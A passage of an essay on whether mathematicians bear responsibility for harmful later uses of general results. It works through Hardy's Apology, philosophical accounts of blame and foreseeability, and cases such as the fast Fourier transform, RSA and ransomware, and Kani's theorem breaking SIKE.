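# What mathematicians owe the world for the later uses of very general mathematics

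## What is being asked, and why is mathematics a hard case?

Mathematicians sometimes prove results so general that they can neither list the later uses nor prevent them. Some of those uses do harm, which raises the question of whether the mathematician owes anybody anything. This is a question about distal responsibility, which is responsibility for a harm that a person contributed to remotely, through the later choices of other people. Mathematicians have argued about it since at least the Second World War, and people who build general methods in artificial intelligence now face a version of it.

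The best-known answer came from G. H. Hardy, a Cambridge number theorist and a pacifist, in a short book called *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). "Real mathematics has no effects on war," he wrote. No one had yet found "any warlike purpose to be served by the theory of numbers or relativity", and he thought it very unlikely that anyone would for many years. He concluded that a real mathematician had a clear conscience. Five years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, and the physics behind them was of the kind Hardy had thought useless. In the 1970s number theory became the basis of ciphers that banks, armies and criminals now use.

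### What Hardy claimed

Hardy thought that "real" mathematics was harmless and "trivial" mathematics was not, though people often remember him as drawing the line between pure and applied. By real mathematics he meant mathematics with permanent aesthetic value, and he counted the physicists Maxwell, Einstein and Dirac among the real mathematicians. Trivial mathematics was the useful remainder, roughly the school algebra, elementary calculus and some mechanics that a good engineer needs. Hardy granted that it had many applications in war. Ballistics and aerodynamics were harder for him to classify, because their technique was too elaborate to call trivial. He still refused to call them real, because he found them "repulsively ugly and intolerably dull".

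*An Annotated Mathematician's Apology* (Hardy and Cain, 2019) reprints Hardy's book with notes by Alan Cain, who defends Hardy against a common misreading. Cain collects twenty quotations from later writers who wrongly suggest that Hardy was proud of being useless, or that he thought beautiful mathematics had to be useless. Hardy took it as a fact about his own day that beautiful mathematics had no military use, and he allowed that this might change. On Cain's reading, he was wrong only about how likely the change was and how soon it would come. This defends Hardy's view of beauty, but it does much less to defend his claim to a clear conscience. He based that claim on a forecast that such mathematics would have no effects on war, so the claim could hold only while the forecast remained correct.

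Hardy had been less comfortable a few months earlier. The passage on war grew out of "Mathematics in war-time", an article he wrote for a Cambridge student magazine in January 1940. There he put quantum mechanics on the harmless list too, but he also wrote of the mathematics of the gunnery workshop, "Indirectly, we are responsible for its existence." He reasoned that gunnery experts need mathematical training, and that the best training is in real mathematics. In the matching passage of the book, he wrote that these experts depend on trivial mathematics, and he left out the admission. The article's argument is better, because a number theorist can contribute to a weapon through students and textbooks even if none of the number theorist's theorems went into it.

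Still, Hardy's failed forecast does not make him guilty of anything. An argument from "this work had a harmful use" to "its author is responsible" needs several more steps, and people who skip them tend to misunderstand each other.

### Uses that the author never chose

A *general result* is a theorem, algorithm or method whose statement mentions no application and which can serve many unrelated ones. A *downstream use* is any later application of a result by people other than its author. If a locksmith teaches an evening class, and one student later opens a neighbour's jammed door while another burgles a house, both are downstream uses of the class. *Dual use* is the property of knowledge or tools that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, as a kitchen knife can. (Export law uses the phrase more narrowly, for goods with both civilian and military uses.)

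*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) describes a classroom exercise that shows how little the mathematics helps in deciding whom to tell about a result. Maurice Chiodo, who has taught a course on the subject at Cambridge since 2016, gives students a standard cryptography problem in which Alice and Bob exchange encrypted messages, Eve listens in, and the student works out that Eve can decrypt them. He then asks whom the student should tell. At first, knowing only this, the students said they would warn Alice and Bob. Chiodo then added that Eve worked for a law enforcement agency that suspected the pair of a crime, and the students switched to telling Eve. When he added that the country had a questionable human rights record and that Alice and Bob were suspected dissidents, they switched back.

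The mathematics did not change. The students needed information about the people, which they could not have found in the proof. The exercise is also easier than real life in one respect, because the student can choose whom to tell, while an author who publishes tells Alice, Bob and Eve at the same time.

The answer can also change over time. Chiodo gives the example of a data centre that the US National Security Agency was reportedly completing in Utah in 2013, with room for about ten exabytes (10<sup>19</sup> bytes). No staff could have read that much, so the agency could only search it. Large language models now make it possible to read such a store and draw inferences from it. The stored data became more dangerous because other people did new mathematical work years later.

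### Blame for the past, duties for the future

The word "responsible" has two senses. *Backward-looking responsibility* means being open to blame for something that has happened. *Forward-looking responsibility* means having a duty to see to something from now on, whether or not one is to blame. *Defining retrospective responsibility* illustrates the backward-looking sense with the usual example of a mother who walks into the kitchen, sees spilt milk and holds her child responsible. If the child is two years old, the mother also has a forward-looking responsibility to make sure the milk is cleaned up, even though she didn't spill it.

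*Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) takes its account of "seeing to it" from the philosopher Robert Goodin. The responsible person has to be satisfied that some process is under way that will bring the result about, check now and then that it is still working, and step in if it fails. She need not do the job herself, and the outcome can still go wrong even if she does everything the duty requires. Giving a mathematician such a duty does not accuse her of anything, but the duty continues after her paper is published, and most mathematicians would find that a strange thing to have agreed to.

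Van de Poel and Sand add that although blame requires control over what happened, a person may reasonably take on a forward-looking responsibility for something still beyond her control, and then seek the control she needs. We usually praise people who do this but do not demand it of everyone. So a mathematician who is not to blame for a misuse might still have good reason to act on it, and the dispute is then over whether she is obliged to.

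Blame has stricter entry conditions. Most accounts share at least three, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012):

- **Causal contribution.** The person's act must have helped to bring the harm about, and she must have had some control over events. The guest who left the garden gate open can share the blame for the lost dog. The guest who never went outside cannot.
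- **Knowledge.** She must have known, or been in a position to know, that harm might follow. A host who serves walnut cake to a guest with an allergy has an excuse if the guest never mentioned it, and none if the guest did.
- **Freedom to do otherwise.** A cashier who empties the till at gunpoint has done nothing blameworthy.

A mathematician who publishes a theorem usually meets the condition of freedom easily, since nobody forces mathematicians to produce theorems. Causal contribution is harder to judge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* observes that to call a captain responsible for a shipwreck is to pick out one person's conduct from among many causes. The captain was on the ship, whereas the mathematician had no say over the engineers who used the theorem to build a weapon. The weapon may not work without that theorem, but the same is true of a great many others.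 Knowledge is even harder to judge if the engineers were born a century after the mathematician died.

### What sets a general result apart

Engineers who design weapons and biologists who work on dangerous pathogens also contribute to harm that others do. Mathematics is a harder case than either, for several reasons that combine.

The statement of a general mathematical result, unlike the design of a bomb, does not show what it could be used for. Müller (2022), in *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education*, asks the reader to imagine a fast method for factoring whole numbers. Mathematicians would rightly call it good mathematics, because they mostly judge mathematics by what it adds to the field. It could also do great damage, since much of digital security depends on factoring being slow, yet its statement would be only about whole numbers.

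A theorem is easy to copy, whereas a bomb requires fissile material and a factory to handle it, both of which governments can guard. Pathogens are closer to theorems than bombs are, because a genome sequence is also text and just as easy to copy. But someone who has the sequence must still make the organism, while a reader who understands a proof already has all of it.

No one can take back a theorem once others have read it. A laboratory can destroy its samples, and a journal can retract a false paper, but retracting a true paper would not make its readers forget the result.

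Mathematicians also cannot control the use of a theorem by owning it, whereas a patent holder can refuse to license an arms manufacturer. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods "as such" from patents. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972) against a patent on a procedure for converting numbers into binary form, because the patent would in practice have covered the algorithm itself. Inventors can patent some applications of mathematics. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology held an American patent on the RSA cipher, which encrypts messages using large prime numbers, from 1983 to 2000, but nobody has ever owned Euler's eighteenth-century theorem, on which the cipher rests.

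Finally, people use a general result in almost everything they build later, both good and bad, so an author who withholds it withholds it from everyone. The philosopher C. D. Broad and the novelist C. P. Snow, two friends who read Hardy's manuscript, made a similar point to him. They said that even if every war killed ten million people, science would still have lengthened the average life, and Hardy did not dispute this.

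Not everything mathematicians make is general in this way, and one of Chiodo's cases includes both kinds of product. The number field sieve is a technique from algebraic number theory. Among its uses is attacking a common method by which two computers agree on a secret key. The method uses a large prime number, and nearly all the work of the attack depends on that prime alone. In 2015 a team of security researchers estimated that a state could do this work for one widely used prime, 1,024 binary digits long, in under a year, on hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Chiodo calculates that the resulting lookup table would take up a little over six terabytes, small enough to carry in a backpack.

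The table is much more like a weapon than a theorem. It works against one prime, somebody has to decide to pay for it, and its owner can lock it up or delete it. Chiodo's warning about tools that are "hard to make, easy to lose, and devastating if lost" fits the table well, but not the sieve, which has been in the open literature for decades. Most real work falls between the two, so some authors can plead generality more than others.

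### Where the mathematician does have a choice

An author who cannot control how others later use her result still makes decisions before and after it exists. She could decide differently at five points.

1. **Which problem to work on.** This choice carries most weight where the problem has an obvious customer, as ballistics did, and least where nobody can think of one.
2. **Whose money to take.** The theorem is the same whoever pays for it, but the payer may get a say in what comes next. Alexander Grothendieck, one of the leading mathematicians of the last century, left his institute in 1970 over military funding.
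3. **Whether to publish.** This is the last moment at which the author can keep the result from anyone.
4. **Whom to help apply it.** Engineers often need an expert long after the paper is out, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, refused after the Second World War to help the designers of guided missiles. Chiodo's course began with this choice, in a nine-minute talk to students on the day of a careers fair in 2015, about whose hands they might be putting their tools into.
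5. **What to say about its uses.** Hardy made this choice in print, and told his readers that there was nothing to worry about.

People tend to take one of four positions on what mathematicians owe. Defenders of *exemption* hold that responsibility for a use lies with the user. *Is there Ethics in Mathematics?* (2025) describes this view as widespread among mathematicians. Defenders of *withdrawal* hold that mathematicians who cannot prevent harmful uses should stop supplying the work, by turning down money and collaborators or by leaving research altogether. Defenders of *steering* hold that mathematicians should stay in the field and use what influence they have to make good uses easier and bad ones harder. Defenders of a *shared professional duty* hold that the task is too large for individuals, so societies, journals and university departments must take it on.

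## How does an abstract result end up in a harmful use?

How much a mathematician owes under each of these positions depends on how results reach their users and on what the people who pass them on know at the time. The fast Fourier transform, the RSA cipher and a 1997 theorem about curves all went from pure mathematics to uses that did harm, or easily could have. Each case is documented well enough to say roughly who knew what.

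### The fast Fourier transform

A Fourier transform takes a signal, such as a microphone's voltage measured a thousand times, and computes how much of each frequency the signal contains. It can be used to pick a single instrument out of a recording, or a submarine's engine out of ocean noise. The difficulty used to be the amount of computation. With N measurements there are N frequencies to work out, and each depends on all N measurements, so the direct method takes about N² operations, or a little over a million for N = 1,024.

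The fast method splits a long transform into many short ones and combines the results. If N is a product a × b, this takes about N(a + b) operations. Since 1,024 is 32 × 32, the total for 1,024 points falls to about 1,024 × 64, or 65,536. The short transforms can be split in the same way, and splitting all the way down to pairs brings the total to about N log₂ N, where log₂ N is the number of times one can halve N before reaching 1. For 1,024 that number is ten, so the total is about 10,000 operations, a hundredth of the original million. The saving grows with N. Cooley (1987), in *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm*, recalls an astronomical record of 512,000 points, for which the fast method cut the work more than ten-thousandfold.

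Carl Friedrich Gauss had the essentials of the fast Fourier transform in the early nineteenth century, in a Latin text that his editors printed in 1866, after his death. G. C. Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos published a version in 1942 and remarked that one could apply their halving step "twice or three times". They were thinking of people with desk calculators, who would need 140 minutes to get 64 coefficients, and apparently didn't imagine that anyone would want to apply it ten times.

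The step that mattered came in 1963, when the statistician John Tukey showed the idea to Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had designed the first working hydrogen bomb at 23. They were sitting next to each other at a meeting of President Kennedy's science advisers. In an interview with Zorpette (2024), *How the Designer of the First Hydrogen Bomb Got the Gig*, Garwin says he then asked IBM's head of mathematics for someone who could program the idea, and got James Cooley.

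Garwin told Cooley that he wanted to study the spins in a crystal of helium-3. Cooley later learned that Garwin was "far more interested" in using seismometers to detect Soviet nuclear tests from a distance. The Soviet Union would not allow inspections on its territory, which was holding up a test ban. Garwin also wanted to hear submarines from far away. Cooley didn't see why the method was important and put his own research first, until Garwin started telephoning him and sometimes his manager.

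Garwin and Cooley both told this story decades later, and their accounts differ in places. In *A Fireside Chat with Dick Garwin*, Garwin (2021) asked people to rely on his own version of his motives, because Cooley hadn't known much about why Garwin was interested. That is a reason to be careful with Cooley's account of what Garwin wanted, but Garwin was also confirming that Cooley wrote the program without knowing much about what it was for.

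IBM then gave up any control it might have had over the algorithm. A patent attorney who happened to attend the mathematics seminar suggested a patent, but at a meeting IBM decided to put the algorithm in the public domain. As part of that plan, Cooley wrote his paper with Tukey, which came out in April 1965. Garwin also persuaded IBM to give the program away, and told people they could write in for it. "But mostly, they weren't persuaded," he told Zorpette. IBM eventually ran full-page advertisements in *Scientific American*. Even a free algorithm with a hundredfold saving needed somebody to promote it, which suggests that an author's later help can matter as much as the paper.

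The nuclear-test seismologists needed less persuading. McCowan wrote *Finite Fourier Transform Theory and Its Application to the Computation of Convolutions* (1967) for the Nuclear Test Detection Office of the Pentagon's research agency. His program listing is dated 26 February 1966, ten months after the Cooley–Tukey paper, and he cites a private communication from Cooley dated 1964. The Cooley–Tukey algorithm made his group's calculations three or four times faster, and sometimes ten times faster. His report was under export controls, although the algorithm had appeared in a public journal two years earlier.

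By 1971 the method had dedicated hardware. Chwastyk (1971) describes a machine at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory that transformed 4,096 data points in under 12 milliseconds. Engineers were using it on radar, sonar and seismic signals. An echo from a moving aircraft comes back at a slightly different frequency, so a radar that sorts echoes by frequency can tell the aircraft from the hillside behind it. This is useful to both air traffic controllers and missile battery crews.

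Meanwhile, Thomas Stockham at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the transform to clean up old Enrico Caruso records, and he later founded a digital recording company. Heart surgeons came to the early workshops. Magnetic resonance scanners now use the transform to turn radio signals from the body into pictures. In *James W. Cooley*, a memorial tribute, Schafer (2019) says Cooley often expressed surprise at how people received his work.

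The first military use is hard to call harmful, since better detection makes a test ban easier to enforce. The more troubling uses came through radar and sonar, whose engineers could work from the published paper. Cooley was also not the only source of a fast transform. Lloyd Welch, a mathematician at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, worked one out on his own at almost the same time because a colleague needed it. Garwin (2022), in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, guesses that his own pushing probably saved a couple of years.

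### From Euler's theorem to ransomware

People took much longer to find a use for the number theory that Hardy thought harmless. In 1763 Leonhard Euler published a theorem about remainders that had nothing to do with secrecy. For example, if you multiply together 20 copies of any whole number that shares no factor with 33, then divide the result by 33, the remainder is always 1.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of a public-key cipher, in which anyone can lock a message but only the recipient can unlock it. British government mathematicians had already had the idea in secret. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used Euler's theorem to build such a cipher, called RSA after their initials. It works as follows with very small numbers.

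1. Alice picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She also works out (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.
2. She picks the number 3 as her public exponent. She then looks for a number that gives one more than a multiple of 20 when multiplied by 3, and finds 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. She publishes 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps 7 to herself.
3. Bob wants to send her the number 4. He computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
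4. Alice computes 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

Raising the message to the power 3 and then to the power 7 multiplies 21 copies of it together. By Euler's theorem, twenty of those copies multiply to 1 modulo 33, which leaves the message itself. An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31, and could work out Alice's secret 7 by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Factoring 33 is easy, but modern keys commonly use a product more than 600 digits long, and nobody has publicly factored a properly chosen product of that size. The cipher's security therefore depends on a *hardness assumption*, an unproved belief that a mathematical problem (here, factoring) cannot be solved quickly.

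People soon used RSA to protect themselves. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner, released PGP, a free program that used RSA to encrypt email, and human rights groups adopted it. A few years later Netscape built RSA into its web browser so that shoppers could send card numbers to a website without thieves reading them.

With RSA encryption, a person who can lock a message need not be able to unlock it. This property protects private messages, but it is also useful to extortionists. A criminal who scrambles a victim's files with an ordinary cipher has to put the key in the malicious program, and an analyst may be able to extract it, as happened with an early ransom program in 1989. With RSA, the criminal puts only the public key in the program and keeps the private key needed to recover the files. The cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described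 this attack at a conference in 1996, as a warning. In 2013 criminals released CryptoLocker, which carried out the attack on a large scale with 2,048-bit RSA keys. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which also used RSA, hit about a third of hospital trusts in England, and the health service estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

Euler could not have known any of this. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman knew they were building a cipher, so they could expect some criminals to hide things with it, but expecting that is different from expecting extortion. Young and Yung knew what the attack would be seventeen years before CryptoLocker, but the people who ran CryptoLocker were the first in this sequence who meant to hurt anyone.

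### Kani's theorem and a broken cipher

Euler's theorem went into the making of a cipher. Ernst Kani's went into the breaking of one, and the route was much shorter.

Kani, a number theorist at Queen's University in Ontario, published a paper in 1997 counting certain curves of genus two. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1, together with a rule for adding two of its points to get a third. Curves of genus two are one step more complicated. Mathematicians can glue two elliptic curves into a two-dimensional object, which usually comes from a curve of genus two. Occasionally it splits into two elliptic curves instead. To count correctly, Kani needed to know exactly when this happens, and he proved a criterion for it.

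Fourteen years later, David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, a way for two people to agree on a secret key. They wanted it to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone built a large enough one. Each party's secret is a route through an enormous network of elliptic curves, in which each step is a map from one curve to the next. Everybody can see where the route starts and ends, and for the exchange to work, each party must also publish where the route carries certain points of the starting curve. Cryptographers had worried about this extra information for years, and in 2017 Christophe Petit showed that it was enough to break some altered versions of SIDH, though not the standard one.

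SIKE, the version of SIDH meant for real use, entered the US government's competition for new encryption standards in 2017. On 5 July 2022 the organisers kept it for another round of study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, at the Belgian university KU Leuven, posted an attack that recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor.

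Kani's criterion gave the attackers a way to check a guess. The attacker guesses the first small piece of the secret route, uses that guess and the published points to glue two elliptic curves together, and follows a chain of maps from the glued object. If the guess is right, the criterion guarantees that the object at the end of the chain splits into two elliptic curves. If the guess is wrong, it almost certainly doesn't split. The attacker can therefore find the route a piece at a time, like a thief with a combination lock that clicks whenever one wheel is in the right place. In the version that was broken in an hour, one party's route had 137 steps with about three choices at each. Trying whole routes would mean about 3¹³⁷ possibilities, a number with 66 digits, while checking each step in turn takes a few hundred tests.

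No one is known to have come to harm from this. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on live web traffic in 2019, but only alongside a conventional cipher that would have protected users if SIKE failed, and publication of the attack stopped anyone from seriously adopting the scheme. More worryingly, SIKE could have become a standard and an intelligence agency could then have found the attack and kept it secret, since Kani's theorem had been in university libraries since 1997. Jao told Ars Technica that the mathematics was decades old and that someone could have noticed the attack at any time. Kani could not have warned SIKE's designers, because the scheme did not exist when he wrote. Within a year of the attack's publication, other cryptographers were using his theorem to design a new digital signature scheme.

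### Radon's transform and the CT scanner

Abstract results often find beneficial uses in the same way. In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon proved that one can reconstruct a function on a plane from its totals along every straight line. A small version of the problem is to find four hidden numbers arranged in a square. If the two rows add up to 5 and 5, the two columns to 4 and 6, and the diagonal from top left to bottom right to 3, then the top row must be 1, 4 and the bottom row 3, 2. An X-ray beam measures such a total, because the amount that comes out the far side depends on how much all the tissue along its path absorbed. With enough beams from enough directions, a computer can draw the slice of the body that they passed through.

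Allan Cormack, a physicist who had supervised radiation work at a Cape Town hospital, published a solution to this problem in 1963 and 1964, to almost no response. He had never heard of Radon, and learned of the 1917 paper only in the early 1970s. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, built a scanner without knowing of Cormack's papers, and doctors in London used it on a patient in October 1971. Cormack and Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979. The CT scanner uses Radon's mathematics, but Radon's paper probably did little to bring it about. Blaming or crediting a mathematician for a later use requires evidence that the paper played some part in it, not merely that it came first.

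### How far is mathematics from its uses?

These four stories were chosen because they are good stories, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. The same is true of the best-known collection, *The unplanned impact of mathematics* (Rowlett, McCartney and colleagues, 2011), published in *Nature*. Peter Rowlett asked members of the British Society for the History of Mathematics for little-known cases and printed seven. One is about quaternions, a nineteenth-century number system that programmers now use to rotate objects in computer games. In a post about the article, also titled *The unplanned impact of mathematics* (The Aperiodical, 2011), Rowlett adds that topology was purely theoretical for about 250 years before people found uses for it in the study of DNA, galaxy formation and robotics.

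Rowlett and colleagues defend curiosity-driven research against funders who want to know its impact in advance. They argue that nobody can tell beforehand which topics will turn out to be useful, so the only option is to let mathematicians work, and wait. If that is right, nobody can tell beforehand which topics will be dangerous either. But their seven cases are all successes that historians remembered, so they cannot show what share of mathematics ever gets used, or what share of the uses do harm.

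Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones tried to measure the first of these in *Science* in 2017. According to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, they joined 32 million research papers and 4.8 million American patents into one network of citations. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step from a patent, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on, counting by the shortest route. Of the papers with at least one citation, 80 per cent were connected to a patent, usually in two to four steps. Mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents.

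This is good evidence that most research is not isolated from technology, and it fits the impression that mathematics reaches technology through other people's papers. It is weaker evidence about responsibility. Some citations may be only a courtesy, and the shortest chain of citations may not be the path the idea took. Inventors cite papers in a patent mainly to mark out what is legally new, and surveys find that many inventors who relied on science cite none of it. Hardly anyone who uses Euler's theorem cites him, because they learned it from a textbook. Secret military work, free software and malware such as CryptoLocker mostly leave no patents. The number of steps in a chain also doesn't show whether the mathematics ended up in a scanner or a missile, or how many years that took.

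### Where the harmful purpose comes in

The years vary a great deal, and they depend on where one starts counting.

| Mathematics | Later use | Years between | Who brought the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss's fast transform, about 1805 | Seismic detection of nuclear tests, 1966 | About 160 | Garwin |
| Euler's theorem, 1763 | CryptoLocker, 2013 | 250 | The extortionists |
| Kani's theorem, 1997 | The break of SIKE, 2022 | 25 | Castryck and Decru |
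| Radon's transform, 1917 | First CT scan of a patient, 1971 | 54 | Cormack and Hounsfield |

The gap in the first row shrinks from 160 years to ten months if the row starts with Cooley and Tukey's paper instead of Gauss, and the gap in the second shrinks from 250 years to 36 if that row starts with RSA. The many people nearer the end of each chain had a much better chance of foreseeing the harmful use. Most of the people between Euler and a locked hospital computer were trying to do something useful. They include the inventors of public-key ciphers and of RSA, the programmers who wrote free encryption libraries, and whoever wrote and spread the malware.

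In the ransomware case, the intention to do harm came last, from people whom none of the mathematicians had met. Defenders of exemption have this pattern in mind. It fits Euler and Kani well, but it fits Cooley less well, because Garwin had his military purposes before Cooley started writing the program. Garwin also worked for the same company, so Cooley could have asked him what else the program was for.

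## If the misuse cannot be foreseen in detail, can the author be blamed for it?

Cooley could have put his question to Garwin, but Euler and Kani had nobody to ask. A mathematician can often be fairly sure that somebody will misuse a widely useful result somehow, even if she cannot picture the misuse. Blaming her for it seems harsh, but a farmer who starts a fire in a dry field cannot excuse himself by saying he didn't know which neighbour's barn would burn.

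Much depends on *foreseeability*, meaning whether a reasonable person in the author's position could have expected the harm, or harm of that kind. Some defenders of exemption think foreseeability doesn't matter, because scientists have no duty to look ahead.

### Bridgman's case for exemption

The physicist Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, made the best-known argument of this sort in his 1947 essay "Scientists and Social Responsibility". Many physicists felt guilty about the atomic bomb at the time, and Bridgman's former student Robert Oppenheimer said in a lecture that year that physicists had "known sin". Bridgman disagreed, and *Time* quoted him in 1948 as saying, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

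Bridgman wrote that understanding nature takes everything people have, so they can "accept no handicaps" in attempting it. Jalloh (2024) explains in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* that the philosopher Heather Douglas later drew two arguments from this. One is that scientific discovery is worth any sacrifice. The other is that responsibility for results would burden scientists so heavily that science would stop working properly, and everyone would lose more than they gained.

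Hardly anyone could accept that discovery justifies any harm. If it did, as Douglas (2003) points out in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, we would happily hand over our children for chemical testing. The argument about burdens is much better, especially for mathematicians. A number theorist who proves a theorem about remainders has no training in forecasting its uses and would probably get them wrong. But this argument weakens as the burden gets lighter, so it can excuse mathematicians from tracing every use of their results but not from making one telephone call.

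Jalloh defends a third reading, on which a scientist at work answers only to the values of science, chiefly intellectual honesty, but can care about anything she likes as a citizen. This fits Bridgman's life. During the war he measured how uranium and plutonium behave under great pressure, and his experiments contributed to the type of bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. In 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein manifesto, which urged peace in the face of the hydrogen bomb. He also wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe in 1946 about the coming bomb tests at Bikini Atoll, because he worried that the argument against the ocean exploding might be weak. He noted that an exploding ocean "would not very much affect a world of dead men", and was most concerned that the public might find out afterwards that the argument had been weak and suppress science.

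The distinction between scientist and citizen doesn't settle whom to blame, though, because the same person holds both roles. If someone ought to have thought about a harm as a citizen, being busy with scientific work doesn't excuse them.

### When someone else's free choice comes in between

Lawyers have a different argument for exemption, which does not depend on any special status for science. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person who intends the harm usually breaks the causal chain between the first person and the harm. In one of their examples, A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames, A has caused the forest fire. If the flames are about to die out and B deliberately pours petrol on them, B has caused it.

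B is an *intervening agent*, a person whose free choice comes between someone's act and the harm. The people who ran CryptoLocker were intervening agents too, because they knew what they were doing, nobody forced them, and they wanted the victims' money. This is a good defence of Euler, with the advantage that most people already reason this way about cigarettes and petrol.

The principle has gaps, however. Hart and Honoré accepted that people can be liable for giving others an opportunity to do harm, if they had a duty to guard against it. In *Stansbie v. Troman*, an English case of 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and took the jewellery. The thief acted freely and knew what he was doing, but the court still made the decorator pay. The principle also does not cover accidents, such as an engineer misapplying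 a theorem in good faith, or complicity, where someone knowingly helps a wrongdoer.

The householder had asked the decorator to lock the door, which would have taken a few seconds. Nobody has given number theorists a similar duty of care, although a profession could in principle impose one on its members. Still, the thief's free choice was not enough to excuse the decorator, because theft was the very risk he should have had in mind. So whether someone else's later choice excuses the first person depends on what the first person ought to have foreseen.

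### Recklessness and negligence

Douglas bases her case against exemption on two ordinary faults, recklessness and negligence, which she takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person creates one unknowingly but should have known. If you burn the brush off your field in a dry summer, you are reckless if you realise that the fire may spread and go ahead anyway, and negligent if the danger never crosses your mind. In both cases you are responsible for the damage to your neighbour's land, even though you didn't intend it.

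Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the reason for taking it. Douglas gives the example of speeding through a city, which is justified to get a badly injured person to hospital but not for fun. So a scientist who foresees some harm can still go ahead if the likely good is large enough.

None of this requires a special ethics for scientists, which weakens one common argument for exempting mathematicians. *Is there Ethics in Mathematics?* rejects the idea that mathematics raises moral issues beyond those that general ethics already covers. Douglas could agree, since the duty not to be reckless or negligent is part of general ethics, and mathematicians would need a special exemption to escape it.

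Some roles do exempt people from ordinary moral duties. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, whereas other people might have to. Douglas argues that this works only because the legal system gives police and prosecutors the job of uncovering crimes. Science has nobody in the equivalent job. If society created one, the overseers would have to follow each project from start to finish, with the power to change decisions, because new risks can turn up at any stage. Scientists would then lose the freedom that the exemption was supposed to protect, so to keep it they have to think about consequences themselves.

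A third possibility is that nobody examines the research and society polices the uses. This is roughly what happens with number theory now. Detectives pursue extortionists, and no official reads papers on curves of genus two. A defender of exemption could say that detectives are to mathematicians what prosecutors are to defence lawyers. That reply is reasonable for harms the police can deal with afterwards, but poor where the damage is hard to undo and only specialists could have foreseen it, as when a widely used cipher turns out to be breakable. Douglas's argument is therefore much stronger against a cryptographer than against a topologist.

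Her test for negligence also suits some fields better than others. She thinks it is fairly easy to establish what a scientist should have considered, because scientists belong to close communities and discuss the implications of their work all the time. Cryptographers do this, but pure mathematicians mostly discuss the implications for other mathematics, so there would be little evidence of what a reasonable number theorist should have worried about.

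### The scientist who did not know

Science for Peace, a Canadian group, reports hearing the objection that responsibility has no place in research because researchers cannot foresee how their work will be used. The philosopher John Forge has done the most to answer it. In *Outcomes of Scientific Research*, the opening chapter of his book on scientists' responsibility, Forge (2008) considers a university scientist whose paper contributes to some technology, though the scientist wanted only to publish it. He argues that calling the work "pure" does not settle the question of responsibility, because pure and applied research differ in their aims, not their content. For example, a clockmaker uses the same relation between a pendulum's length and its swing that Galileo studied.

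Later in the book, Forge turns to the scientist who never thought about uses at all. According to Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir's review of the book, *The Responsible Scientist*, he answers that every scientist is expected to know the rule "science affects people". Scientists move between universities, companies and government, and they apply for grants that mention public benefits, so they can hardly claim not to know it. Forge then asks whether the scientist was in a position to know about the harm. If she was, her ignorance does not excuse her.

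Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, argued that nobody can predict what scientists will find or what others will do with it. Forge denies the first claim, arguing that researchers usually have a good idea of what they will find and that anyone applying for a patent has to describe a use. He partly accepts the second, because some inventions combine several lines of work in a way that nobody could have predicted. He concludes that scientists can sometimes foresee where their research will lead.

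This fits Kani rather well, since he knew what he was trying to count but not what others would do with the answer. But Forge's evidence from patents is of little help with general mathematics, since the law mostly doesn't allow it to be patented. Whether the rule that science affects people applies to number theory also depends on the period. Hardy could honestly believe in 1940 that his subject affected nobody, but someone who works on fast factoring today could not.

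Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir complain that Forge imagines scientists deliberating alone and pays little attention to the competition for money and the pressure from above. They also find his conclusions "rather soft", because he says only that a scientist *may* be responsible for what she did not foresee. The first complaint is fair, but "may" seems about right, given how much the cases vary.

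### Two hundred users

An author might foresee a particular act, such as the WannaCry attack of May 2017, or a kind of harm, such as extortion by encryption. Or she might foresee only that somebody will do something bad.

Blame doesn't require foresight of the particular act. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, causing an explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords decided that there was liability even though nobody could have expected the explosion, because anybody could have expected a lamp to burn a child.

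It is much easier to know that somebody will do something bad. Suppose 200 people use a result independently of one another, and each has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it. The chance that any one of them behaves well is 0.99, so the chance that they all do is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times:

0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.13

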